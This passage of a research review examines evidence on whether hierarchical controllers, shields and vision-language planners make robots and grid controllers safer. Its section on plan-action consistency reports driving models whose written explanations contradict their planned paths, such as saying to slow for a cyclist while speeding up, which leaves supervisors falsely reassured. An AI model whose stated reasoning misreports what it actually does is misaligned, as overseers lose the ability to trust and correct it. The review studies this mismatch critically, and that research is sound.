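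The outage test is more favourable to the hierarchy. Two of its arms had a shield, and the one with the hierarchy survived longer and kept the loading far lower. But the test has no arm with the hierarchy alone, so it can't show whether the hierarchy needed the shield. The veto counts suggest the shield did very little, with only five vetoes across 20 runs (0.25 per run). Malik also tested the hierarchy with a stricter filter, modelled on control barrier functions. With this filter, the hierarchy survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 0.83 and no vetoes. If every intervention counted as a veto, the filter never changed an action, and this was in effect a successful run of the hierarchy alone.

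The shielded flat policy had an average peak loading of 1.14, although Malik describes safety as a property that the shield enforces however bad the policy is. A line failure can overload other lines before the controller acts, and a shield that can only replace a blocked action with doing nothing cannot bring the loading back down. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead can also miss an overload that builds up over several steps. Even on the small grid without forced outages, the shield combined with random actions kept the grid running for only 102 steps on average.

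The paper describes its four arms in conflicting ways, so it is unclear whether any of these results concern hierarchy. In its appendix, the low level of the hierarchy is the shield, so removing the shield leaves a single learned policy that picks actions directly, which is a flat policy. The high level also has little room to plan, because it can only disconnect one line or do nothing. Elsewhere, the paper gives all four arms the same set of actions. The flat arm and the hierarchy-only arm would then be the same kind of controller, and something other than hierarchy would have to explain the difference between 0.88 and 0.98.

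The paper describes the shield-only arm as a random or heuristic policy in one part and a trained flat policy in another. It gives the shield's threshold as 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. For the full system on the large grid, it reports 12.4 vetoes per run in one table and 10.0 in another.

Malik does not explain how a fully connected network trained for the small grid could control the larger one without retraining. Such a network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. The small grid has 20 lines, so the policy chooses among 21 actions, while the larger grid has 59 lines and 60 actions.

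The large-grid test was also too easy for survival to distinguish the arms. In normal conditions on the small grid, where it had trained, the flat policy survived 164 steps on average. It survived all 200 on the larger grid. The paper's results are averages over five runs unless it states otherwise, and it doesn't report how much the runs varied. With so few runs, a difference of 0.01 or even 0.1 in peak loading could be due to chance. The hierarchy's average peak of 0.98 also doesn't establish that it stayed within the limit in every run, since four runs with a peak of 0.96 and one with a peak of 1.06 would give the same average.

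The outage result could also have a simpler explanation than hierarchy. When a grid has just lost a line, disconnecting another often makes things worse, so a policy that has learned to do nothing most of the time could survive for long periods with hardly any vetoes. A controller that always does nothing would have tested this, but Malik's comparison doesn't include one.

### A grid controller with three levels

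Manczak and colleagues built a three-level hierarchy for the 14-substation grid. At the top, a fixed rule lets the controller act only when the most heavily loaded line reaches 95% of its limit. A middle policy then picks one of seven substations, and the lowest policy picks a new configuration for it. The flat policy used for comparison keeps the fixed rule but chooses directly among all 106 configurations, whereas the lowest policy in the hierarchy chooses among 3 to 26. None of these learned controllers had a shield.

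Their test was much longer than Malik's, with a full run lasting 8,064 steps, or 28 days. In the harder version, one of five lines failed at random twice a day and came back after four hours.

The flat and hierarchical controllers both did well without these failures when trained with PPO. With the failures, the hierarchy with learned policies at both lower levels had the best results, but it was also the least consistent across training runs. Some of its runs produced the highest return of any controller and others the lowest. All the controllers reached only about half the return they had achieved without failures.

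This is better evidence for a benefit of hierarchy than Malik's large-grid test, because the two designs differ mainly in how they divide the choice. The benefit is limited, though, because training this hierarchy once may produce the best controller or the worst, and even the better controllers could not reliably keep the grid running.

### Safe subgoals and imagined steps

The maze study, *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* by Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, adds safety enforcement to both levels of HRAC to produce ITES. HRAC is an earlier goal-conditioned hierarchy that has no safety mechanism. Its high level sets a new subgoal every $k$ steps. HRAC trains an extra network to predict whether two states are within $k$ steps of each other, and it penalises the high level for subgoals that are too far away.

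ITES adds two safety terms to the high level. If $w$ is the subgoal, the high-level policy learns to minimise

$$-Q(s,w) + \beta_{1} L_{\text{far}}(s,w) - \beta_{2}\, p_{\text{safe}}(w) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,w).$$

The first two terms, the expected return $Q$ and the penalty $L_{\text{far}}$ for distant subgoals, come from HRAC. The third term rewards subgoals according to their estimated probability of being safe, which comes from a network trained to tell safe states from unsafe ones. It therefore rewards subgoals well inside the safe area more than those just inside its edge.

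With that term alone, the high level could learn to choose a safe subgoal on the far side of an obstacle, which the low level could reach only by a long detour. The last term therefore uses $Q_c$, the expected cost over the rest of the run, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$.

At the low level, ITES uses a second learned model, which predicts the state that follows each action. During training, this model simulates the low-level policy heading for the subgoal for a random number of steps, up to $k-1$, and the policy receives a bonus if the final state is probably safe. Because the number of steps is random, the check covers the whole path on average. Adding up the danger at every simulated step instead made training less stable and the results less safe.

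ITES does all of this during training and doesn't check the robot's actions at run time, so it is a form of constrained training and not a shield. Its Lagrange multiplier adjusts itself, but the designers still have to tune other penalty weights by hand. The weight on safe subgoals is 800 in the maze and 10 in a set of simpler navigation tasks, and the weight on imagined safety is 6 in the maze and 0.001 in the simpler tasks.

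### Flat agents that barely move

The main test, SafeAntMaze, uses a simulated four-legged robot that must get through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze. Each step too close to a wall adds 1 to the cost. A run lasts 500 steps, with a cost limit of 25 for the C-shaped maze and 200 for the W-shaped one. In a third task, a robot arm pushes an object to a target, and the limit is 25 steps with the object in a danger zone. The table gives the success rate and average cost of ITES and some of the flat methods, all of which include a safety mechanism.

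| | C-shaped maze: success | C-shaped maze: cost | W-shaped maze: success | W-shaped maze: cost | Pushing: success | Pushing: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | | 25 | | 200 | | 25 |
| ITES | 88% | 15.2 | 35% | 183 | 42% | 12.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% | 13 | 0% | 216 | 0% | 6.7 |
| CUP | 0% | 6.8 | 0% | 104 | 1% | 46 |
| FOCOPS | 0% | 19.4 | 0% | 141 | 0% | 56 |
| TD3 with a Lagrange multiplier | 13% | 133 | 0% | 129 | 5% | 55 |

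Three flat methods stayed within the cost budget in the C-shaped maze, but mainly because the robot hardly moved. The reward depends on the distance to the goal, but the robot has to move away from the goal to get around the obstacle. A flat agent that improves its reward step by step therefore gets stuck. If it stays in a safe spot, its cost is low, so a low cost is not evidence that it has learned to navigate safely.

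These agents would be a poor baseline for judging the safety of a hierarchy, because a robot that doesn't move can have a lower cost than one that reaches the goal, as CUP does. Another flat method created intermediate goals after failed attempts and trained with them. It reached the goal in 38% of runs in the C-shaped maze, at an average cost of 84. So part of the problem was exploration, as in the earlier ant experiments, and a different training method could reduce it without a hierarchy.

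Flat methods did much better on the simpler navigation tasks than in the mazes. With a car-like robot and a budget of 40, ITES earned a reward of 18.3 at a cost of 21.7, while a flat PPO agent with a Lagrange multiplier earned 13.3 at the same cost. With a simpler robot, ITES earned 19.6 at a cost of 33, while the flat method CUP earned 14.4 at a lower cost of 19. The flat methods' total failure in the mazes therefore reflects the length and difficulty of those tasks and doesn't show that flat policies can't combine safety with progress.

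### Taking the safety terms away

HRAC uses the same hierarchy as ITES but has no safety terms. In the C-shaped maze, both reached the goal in roughly nine runs out of ten, so the hierarchy could solve the task without the safety terms. HRAC-LAG, which adds only a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's high level, had a similar success rate.

The paper reports that ITES reduced cost by 42% but doesn't specify whether the comparison is with HRAC or HRAC-LAG. If the figure refers to ITES's final cost of 15.2, the other method's average cost was about 26, just over the budget of 25. In the pushing task, ITES was also 18% more successful than HRAC. The researchers suggest that the cost helped in this task because it guided the arm as well as constraining it.

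Two other versions of ITES enforce safety at only one level. In the C-shaped maze, the high-level safety terms greatly reduced the cost, and adding low-level safety reduced it further. With safety only at the high level, the cost also varied more, because the robot could still enter the danger zone on its way to a safe subgoal. With safety only at the low level, the cost was higher than in the full system. The choice of subgoal mattered more than the path in this maze, probably because one bad subgoal can lead the robot along a wall for 20 steps.

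Another version removes the high level and trains a flat policy with imagined steps alone. The researchers tested it on one of the simpler navigation tasks, not in the maze, and it had a much higher cost than ITES. They explain that the flat policy could look only ten steps ahead, because the learned model becomes unreliable beyond that. But removing the high level also removed $Q_c$, the estimate of cost over the rest of the run, which flat methods with Lagrange multipliers also learn. The comparison therefore changed both the hierarchy and the enforcement, and a flat policy with imagined steps and a long-term cost estimate might have done considerably better.

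### When the average is within budget

ITES appears to have exceeded its cost budget at least once in the C-shaped maze, although the paper reports that it consistently met the budget across training runs. Its average cost in the maze was 15.2, with a spread of 17.3 over five training runs. Costs can't be negative, so if all the values behind that average were within the budget of 25, their standard deviation could be at most about 14. The paper's plots show spread as a standard deviation, and if 17.3 is also one, at least one of the values was over budget. In the pushing task, the training runs agreed closely, with a cost of 12.8 and a spread of only 0.9.

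As with the delivery robot, keeping the average within budget does not guarantee that any single run stays within it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Limiting total energy use is reasonable there because no single unit of energy does any harm, but the limit has to hold on every trip.

For the robot in the maze, the budget permits 25 unsafe steps in every run, and in the W-shaped maze ITES met its budget even though the robot was too close to a wall for 183 of 500 steps. That may be acceptable when an unsafe step is only a warning that the robot is near a wall, but it would be disastrous if each unsafe step were a fall down the stairs.

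### Four arms with four robots

An earlier study, *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to the full four-arm design. The researchers trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles. The flat policy used soft actor-critic, and the other arms added subgoals, a constraint on time spent near obstacles, or both. Each cell in the table gives the success rate followed by the collision rate.

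| | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot | Sweeping robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 61.3% / 12.3% | 30.1% / 77.6% | 8% / 15% | 55% / 5% |
| Flat with constraint | 53.6% / 3.5% | 56.2% / 4.1% | 2% / 10% | 47% / 0% |
| Subgoals | 88.6% / 11.1% | 75.8% / 23.9% | 74.1% / 20% | 100% / 0% |
| Subgoals with constraint | 92.5% / 2.5% | 74.8% / 5.1% | 79.2% / 5.8% | 100% / 0% |

Subgoals raised the success rate of every robot. The constraint mainly reduced collisions. In policies trained with subgoals, it cut the collision rate by 71% to 79% for the three robots that had any collisions. It also reduced collisions for the flat policies, although the flat four-legged robot hardly ever reached its goal.

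Subgoals barely changed the collision rate for the point robot, reduced it to zero for the sweeping robot and raised it from 15% to 20% for the four-legged robot. The flat car's reported success and collision rates can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100% and a collision ends an attempt in failure. The four-legged robot's increase is partly a result of getting further. Its flat version had almost two collisions for every success, while the version with subgoals had about one for every four. The version with subgoals is therefore the better choice for completing deliveries, unless only the number of collisions matters.

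The sweeping robot trained with subgoals had no collisions, even without the constraint. However, it spent about 13 steps per successful run close to obstacles, compared with one step when it also had the constraint. A robot can therefore have no collisions in testing without keeping a safe distance from obstacles.

All four arms also received a large penalty for collisions during training, so the version with only subgoals was still trained to avoid them. Malik's agents similarly earned less reward when lines were overloaded. The arms without explicit enforcement therefore show what hierarchy achieves with an ordinary reward that discourages failure. A hierarchy trained without such a reward could be more dangerous.

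Unlike the other researchers, Angulo and colleagues use subgoals only to train the policy, which learns to act towards its final goal as it would towards a well-chosen subgoal. The robot then runs a flat policy. The table therefore measures the effect of hierarchical training. It includes a flat policy, trained with subgoals and a constraint, that reached the goal in at least 74.8% of attempts with a collision rate of at most 5.8%. This suggests that the flat policies in SafeAntMaze failed because of the particular ways they were trained.

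### A shield on whole skills

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses the hierarchy when it acts. It drives through a simulated city laid out as a grid, with four options that take it to the next junction to the left, right, up or down. A military zone is always off limits, and at school time pedestrians stand on the shortest route to the goal. Any violation ends the run.

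The shield estimates how likely each option is to finish without a violation. A set of rules gives the probability that a single step is safe, and the safety of an option is the expected product of these probabilities over its steps. The agent learns these values from experience, much as it learns a value function, so it needs no model of the city. The shield then changes the probability of choosing each option:

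$$\Pi^+(o|s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}|s,o)\,\Pi(o|s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe}|s,o')\,\Pi(o'|s)}$$

If the high-level policy $\Pi$ gives two options equal probability and they are 90% and 10% safe, the shielded policy $\Pi^+$ chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, so it still sometimes takes the dangerous one. If both options are only 10% safe, the shield leaves their probabilities unchanged, because its effect depends only on their relative safety. This enforcement is weaker than a shield that blocks every unsafe action.

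On the larger of two maps, the flat agents had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, with or without a one-step shield. The agent with options but no enforcement solved the task with many violations. With the option shield, the agent still solved the task, and violations during training fell by 87% when it learned the safety estimates as it went along and to nearly zero when it had learned them beforehand. Of these results, the comparison between the option agents with and without the shield shows most clearly what enforcement adds to a hierarchy, because the options and the learning algorithm stayed the same.

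An agent with a hierarchy can also become too cautious to reach its goal, a failure that Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov blame on flat policies in the mazes. When Ascari and colleagues replaced the shield with penalties for violations, the agent with options never reached the goal on the larger map, even with the smallest penalty they tried. With a Lagrange multiplier, the result depended on how fast the multiplier rose. At a cost limit of zero, the agent solved the task at the slowest setting, with about 820 violations during training. At the fastest setting, it had about 210 violations but never reached the goal.

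On the smaller map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of having to repeat its previous move. All the agents learned to reach the goal there, which makes them easier to compare. The option shield had 75% fewer violations than a flat agent with a one-step shield, or 98% fewer with safety estimates learned beforehand. A one-step shield can approve a move because the next square is empty, and the forced repeat may then carry the agent into a pedestrian. The option shield looks further ahead, but a flat policy can also use a long-range safety estimate, and the paper cites a method that learns one for single actions. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for longer foresight as for hierarchy.

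### Hierarchy without enforcement

Ahmad and colleagues ran another test of partial enforcement in their traffic experiments, keeping the same controller but switching off, with a probability of one half, the constraints that keep cars on the road. The share of cars that succeeded fell from 99% to 60% at the roundabout and from 99% to 55% at the bottleneck. It fell less in the other layouts, to 80% at the intersection, 91% when merging and 92% at the tollgate. The hierarchy did not change, so the loss came from the missing constraints.

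Malik's study enforces safety at runtime, but its hierarchy is so thin that it may be a flat policy with a shield. The maze study has a real hierarchy but enforces safety only through training. In both, the version without enforcement came closer to danger than the full system. Malik's hierarchy reached a peak loading of 0.98 without the shield and 0.87 with it. HRAC, which lacks the maze study's enforcement, solved the maze but did not account for how long the robot spent beside the walls. Neither study provides evidence that hierarchy alone keeps a system within its limits.

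The experiments also do not show that decomposition alone makes a system reliably safer than a flat policy. Decomposition did worse than a flat policy on Malik's large grid, did better on average but inconsistently in Manczak and colleagues' experiments, and had effects that varied by robot in Angulo and colleagues' experiments. One reason is that a hierarchy often enables an agent to do more. For example, the driving agent with options encountered the pedestrians in places that the flat agents never reached.

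Combining enforcement with hierarchy gave the more promising result. Constrained flat agents often stopped making progress, while agents trained with subgoals or options could usually meet the constraint and still reach the goal. A hierarchy may therefore let a designer enforce constraints more strictly. But the robots that Angulo and colleagues trained kept this advantage with a flat policy at runtime, so at least some of it comes from training with subgoals rather than from acting with two levels.

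## Physical robots and vision-language planners

Most of the controlled experiments so far took place in simulation. A physical robot is a harder test of robustness because it has friction, delays and sensor noise that no simulator reproduces exactly. Experiments on robots are also slow and expensive, so researchers often compare a hierarchy with flat policies in simulation and then run only the hierarchy on hardware. We can't learn from those hardware runs whether a flat policy would have failed there.

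### Legged robots

Engineers usually control legged robots in layers, as *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) notes. A navigation policy issues a command, such as a walking speed and direction, and a locomotion controller moves the legs to match it. The navigation layer needs a simplified model of the robot's body, which can be too simple. *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that these layers often treat the robot as able to move freely in any direction, which a four-legged robot can't do. A command to sidestep a passer-by may then produce a large tracking error when the robot has the least room to deviate. The paper's controller is inspired by end-to-end policies, which map sensor readings straight to actions. Its designers built it for dense, moving crowds and ran it on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

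*Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026) compares a hierarchical policy with an end-to-end one on jumping. The end-to-end policy earned a high task reward, but its joint commands were jerky and the robot jumped aggressively. The hierarchy's low level had already learned a fixed set of dynamic skills, so its advantage may come as much from this earlier training as from the split into levels. The hierarchy's high level also has less control over each joint, because it commands only velocities. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) also compares a hierarchy with an end-to-end policy, on rough ground, and reports that the hierarchy, which plans footsteps, could cope with terrain outside its training environment.

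Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, split walking into two levels, with a slow policy that adapts the gait to save energy and a fast one that moves the joints. They argue that an end-to-end policy has to learn its gait, joint movements and energy use all at once, which makes the result very sensitive to the design of the reward. Their controller used less energy than single-policy and hierarchical alternatives over a wide range of speeds and stayed robust on rough and sloping ground. They report that it transfers to a real robot without further training, but they compared it with the alternatives in simulation.

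A hierarchy can also make it harder to move from simulation to hardware. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of two-legged robots, describes hierarchies as modular and easier to interpret. It also notes that the low level has to cope with contact, friction, delay and motor limits that differ between the simulator and the robot. The dynamics then change for a high-level policy trained on top of a simulated low level, because the same command no longer produces the same movement.

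Layered and end-to-end controllers have both worked on real legged robots, but researchers have rarely compared their robustness by pushing or loading the same robot under both designs.

### A satellite inspection with one real drone

*Stability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Inspection* (Lei, Lippay and colleagues, 2024) follows a single learned hierarchy from its training environment to hardware. Three spacecraft have to visit 20 inspection points around a target satellite. A high-level policy chooses the next point for each spacecraft, and a low-level policy fires the thrusters to get there. The two policies were trained separately in very simple environments. The high-level policy was trained on a graph where all three spacecraft jump instantly and simultaneously from point to point. The low-level policy was trained to fly one spacecraft to one target.

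Lei and colleagues then joined the two policies and tested them in increasingly realistic settings. The first was a simple simulation of orbital motion. The second added a disturbance from the Earth's uneven shape and a safety filter. In the third, a drone flying in a laboratory stood in for one of the three spacecraft, with its movements scaled up to orbital distances, while the other two were simulated.

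| | Simple simulation (average of 50 trials) | Detailed simulation (one trial) | With one real drone (one trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points visited | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Time (seconds) | 1,106 | 1,720 | 1,485 |
| Distance (metres) | 10,720 | 11,473 | 12,962 |

The hierarchy always finished the inspection, so Lei and colleagues conclude that it is robust. But the detailed simulation kept running until the spacecraft had visited every point, which makes finishing weaker evidence than it seems. The times and distances are more informative. With the real drone, the inspection took about a third longer and covered about a fifth more distance than in the simple simulation. In the detailed simulation, the spacecraft also went back to some points they had already inspected, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the spacecraft no longer moving in step.

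The safety filter used control barrier functions to keep the spacecraft at least 50 metres apart and below 3 metres per second. In the drone trial, the distance constraint was never active, but the spacecraft exceeded the speed limit several times. The filter treats both limits as soft constraints. Its optimisation problem includes slack variables that let it violate a limit in exchange for a penalty, so a solution exists even when constraints conflict. The drone also wobbled slightly around its targets, and scaling up its movements turned the wobbles into spikes in speed.

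The trial was one successful run of a hierarchy with enforcement, and two-thirds of the hardware was simulated. It included no flat policy and no version without the filter.

### Planners that write instructions

In many of the newest robots, the high level is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes a short instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl". A vision-language-action model (VLA) then turns the instruction and the camera images into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's current version, in which the planner breaks down tasks that last several minutes, passes the steps to a VLA and tracks progress until the task is done.

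*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study from June 2026, describes such systems as a form of the options framework. The instruction selects the option, the VLA is the option's policy, and a termination rule determines when control returns to the planner. The start set is missing, because the planner may issue any instruction in any state. The study's closest equivalent is a line in the planner's prompt telling it to consider what the VLA can do.

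The study compared three setups in a simulation of ALOHA, a two-armed robot that works at a table. All three used the same vision-language-action model (VLA) and received the same task description. The flat setup passed the description directly to the VLA. Each category had five tasks, with 200 trials of each task. In a smaller test, a real ALOHA robot had to put fruits on plates of the matching colour.

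| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Real robot, fruits placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat VLA | 70% | 25% | 51% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple hierarchy | 70% | 41% | 66% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78% | 67% | 81% | 12 of 15 |

The simple hierarchy made no difference on short tasks, which resemble the recordings that VLAs train on. It helped when the robot had to combine several familiar steps or interpret an indirect request, which is a form of robustness to unfamiliar tasks. For example, the planner can turn "put the sourest fruit in the bowl" into an instruction to pick up the lime. However, the planner is a second large model with extensive general knowledge, and according to the study, training a model on robot actions often damages its ability to reason. The hierarchical and flat systems therefore differ in general knowledge as well as in number of levels.

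The best hierarchy had further advantages. Its planner reasoned at length before answering and received a text description of the scene. In simulation, this description included data taken directly from the simulator about which objects were touching. A success detector with the same privileged information decided when each step was complete. The planner also had notes from ten earlier attempts at the same task, while the flat VLA got no such practice.

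Separate tests measured roughly how much these additions helped on long tasks. With images alone, a standard version of the hierarchy succeeded in 39% of trials. Adding a description based on the positions of objects in the image raised this to 48%, and adding the simulator's contact information raised it to 52%. Starting from that 52% version, adding notes from earlier attempts raised success to 60%, while adding the privileged success detector instead raised it to 57%. A real robot could have much of this without a simulator. On the real ALOHA, the hierarchy used only object positions from its cameras and a success detector with no simulator information, yet it placed four times as many fruits as the flat VLA. That test had only five trials of three fruits each, so the gap between 9 and 12 could easily be chance.

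In one of those trials, the robot also recovered from putting a fruit in the wrong place, because the planner gave new instructions until the fruit was on the right plate. This kind of robustness depends on noticing the failure. In simulation, random errors in 10% of the success detector's checks did no harm, but frequent false reports of success hurt performance badly, because the planner moved on before the step was finished. In terms of the hand-over condition, the next skill then started from a state it wasn't meant for.

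### When training the low level backfires

The same study repeated the comparison with different models and a different simulator, and the arms ranked in the same order, at 43%, 70% and 84%. When the researchers then fine-tuned the second system's VLA on a single instruction, the hierarchy's success rate fell from 73% to 32% because the VLA had become less responsive to other instructions.

In the ALOHA simulation, the researchers fine-tuned a small VLA on demonstrations from the test environment, which should have helped. Success fell from 63% to 55% on short tasks and from 41% to 7.5% on long ones. A low-level policy can therefore be fairly competent with familiar requests but almost useless to a planner that words its requests differently. By contrast, in both systems a larger planner did no better than a small one that could reason before answering.

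### Moving objects and delay

The scenes in the DeepMind study were static and the researchers assumed that delay didn't matter, both of which they name as limitations. Moving scenes and delay are probably the most important conditions to test for robustness, because a planner that can't react in time may lose the advantage it has in a static scene.

The study recommends running the VLA for about four to eight seconds before the planner checks the scene again. If someone takes away the cup the robot is reaching for, the robot may therefore keep following the old instruction for several seconds, compared with half a second for the delivery robot.

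Researchers have begun to test VLAs, mostly without a planner above them, on moving targets. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested two VLAs with a 200-millisecond computing delay on a target moving at 10 centimetres per second. On one task, they succeeded in 48.5% and 57% of attempts when the robot paused to wait for each new set of actions, and in 81.5% and 92% when it kept moving while the model computed. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) likewise attributes much of a VLA's reactivity to how engineers run it, and reports that lower delay alone did not help. A comparison of a flat VLA with a hierarchy on moving objects would therefore need to run both in the same way, or the execution method could account for the result.

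Adding a faster level below a slow planner can also help. The system in *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) calls a slow planning module once every 16 actions, and a small module corrects each action in about 2 milliseconds using the latest camera image. On stationary objects, the system did no better than the same planner without the fast module, and slightly worse on one set of tasks. It helped mainly when the target moved after the planner had chosen its actions. Control engineers have long made the same argument for a fast inner loop, but it supports a hierarchy only if the lower level gets fresh observations.

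### Reading the plan

People may be able to supervise a robot more easily if they can read its subgoals. Fraunhofer's *Hierarchical structures can be the key to safe and efficient AI systems* makes the related argument that the smaller problems in a hierarchy should be easier to understand and verify, though it offers no measurements. It points to car and aircraft makers, who have long built safety-critical systems from modules, partly because engineers can then trace a failure to its source.

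Some hierarchies have subgoals that people cannot read, as Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge. An operator can follow the satellite planner because its subgoals are numbered points that its designers chose. A policy that learns its own subgoals may represent them as a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Planners that write their subgoals in English avoid this problem, but those subgoals can still fail to mention a danger.

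In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent controlled a simulated robot arm through software tools, and seven of its test runs ended with unsafe contact. The researchers replayed all seven and found that the first contact always involved the rear of the gripper's right finger, which sat 12 millimetres below the fingertip. The tools reported only the tip's position, so the agent had no information about how close the rear of the finger was to contact. A supervisor reading the agent's plan would have had no warning either.

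### Whether the robot does what the plan says

Overseeing a robot through its plans also requires the low level to carry them out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a single VLA that writes a plan in words before it acts in *Do What You Say*. On familiar tasks in simulation, its plans were always correct. Most failures came from actions that didn't match the plan, such as picking up the cream cheese after writing that it needed the soup.

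The mismatch is easier to measure in driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path. They trained one model in six ways and tested each version on about 20,000 scenes from German roads. The path matched the named manoeuvre in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the training. The version with the most accurate paths matched in only 74%, so accurate driving didn't guarantee accurate statements. (Another AI model judged the matches. On this question it had agreed with the majority of human annotators in 83 of 94 cases.)

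In one scene, the researchers added a cyclist to the road. The version trained only for accurate paths produced text saying it should slow down, but its planned path sped up, so a supervisor who read the text would have been falsely reassured. The version whose statements best matched its planned paths had been trained for that consistency, and it planned to brake. Even so, a consistent statement may not cause the action. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could, in effect, choose its path first and then produce an explanation that fits it.

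Each of these is a single model that writes a plan and then acts on it. A separate planner and VLA could behave differently. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how VLAs respond to advice from another model. They distinguish instructions about what to do, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from instructions about how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end".

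They collected failed attempts by five VLAs in simulation and had another model write a correction for each failure. Each VLA then tried again from the same starting point with the correction, with a version that said the opposite, or with no correction but a new random seed. For the three general-purpose VLAs, 13% of the failures became successes with the correction, 12% with its opposite, and 28% with only a new seed. The comparison with a new seed is biased a little against the corrections, because those attempts kept the seed that had already led to failure. The comparison between a correction and its opposite doesn't have this problem, and it showed no clear difference for any of the five VLAs. When a correction specified a direction, the robot moved that way about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

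Advice from a planner during the task did not help much either. The success rate of the general-purpose VLAs fell from 69% to 57% when the planner gave a new instruction at every check, and hardly changed when it gave one only after detecting a failure.

This seems to contradict the DeepMind study, where a planner's instructions greatly improved performance. The results probably differ because the planners gave different kinds of instructions. The DeepMind planner replaced a long task with short, familiar ones, so its instructions specified what to do. The planner in the second study left the task unchanged and added advice about how to do it. Many safety corrections are also about how to do a task, such as going round a barrier, holding a knife by its handle, or moving more slowly near an edge. A VLA may therefore follow a planner well enough to complete long tasks and still fail to follow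 the corrections that a human supervisor would most want to make.

### Why VLAs ignore words, and what helps

A standard robot recording has one instruction for the whole episode, so a vision-language-action (VLA) model can often learn to act from the images alone. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without any instructions and tested it on 24 simulated tasks. The model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. A high score on such tasks is therefore poor evidence that a robot follows its instructions.

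A word can also trigger a movement learned in training when the scene calls for a different one. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" was paired with a downward movement during training. When the researchers moved the red object to the top and asked for it, the robot could still move down. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a robot in a familiar scene does the usual task regardless of the instruction.

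Better training data partly solves this. Park and colleagues retrained their VLAs with descriptions of each part of a movement, and the robots then followed the direction given in a correction about 84% of the time. However, task success didn't consistently improve, and none of the models could reliably follow a prescribed path around a transparent barrier. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) expanded 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands, including single motions and exact points in the camera image. On a physical arm, planners that could choose among these kinds of command outperformed earlier hierarchies. The experiments measured task performance, but finer commands should also make the robot easier to supervise.

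Another remedy is to check the actions against the plan before the robot moves. Wu and colleagues generated ten candidate action sequences, simulated the outcome of each and had a vision-language model judge whether it fulfilled the written plan. The robot carried out the first sequence that passed. This raised the success rate by up to 15 percentage points on new combinations of familiar skills. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, the success rate was only 45%, though this was more than 17 points above the next-best method.

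The check works like a shield, but its purpose is to complete the task, and it would need changes before it could protect anyone. The judge is given only the first image of the episode and the predicted final image, so it might pass a sequence that knocks over a glass on the way to the right result. The simulated outcomes were also nearly perfect because the test ran in a simulator. A real robot would have to rely on a learned or hand-built model of its surroundings.

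### How Google DeepMind describes its safety layers

Google DeepMind recommends several layers of protection for its robots rather than relying on the split between planner and VLA to make them safe. According to the model card for its on-device VLA, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a reasoning model should judge whether an action makes sense and is safe in context, low-level controllers should handle collisions, balance and force, and the hardware should have its own safety mechanisms. The high level has a safety role in this scheme only because engineers trained and tested it for that role. Parada describes a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

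Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together stop most hazards. They provide less protection when they miss the same hazards. Suppose a planner and a collision controller each miss 10% of hazards. If their failures are independent, only 1% of hazards get past both. If both use the same camera and fail whenever glare blinds it, up to 10% could get past both. In the navigation experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the monitor failed in this way because it used the same false sensor readings as the policy.

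Parada reports that the newest planner is better at detecting people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop if somebody comes too close. Such a stop needs a much faster check than ordinary planning does. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 12 metres in eight seconds, so a planner that checked the scene only once every eight seconds could miss the whole approach. On a safety page about an earlier generation of its models, Google DeepMind describes stopping for people as part of its ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

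The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, which includes healthcare, transport and any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property.
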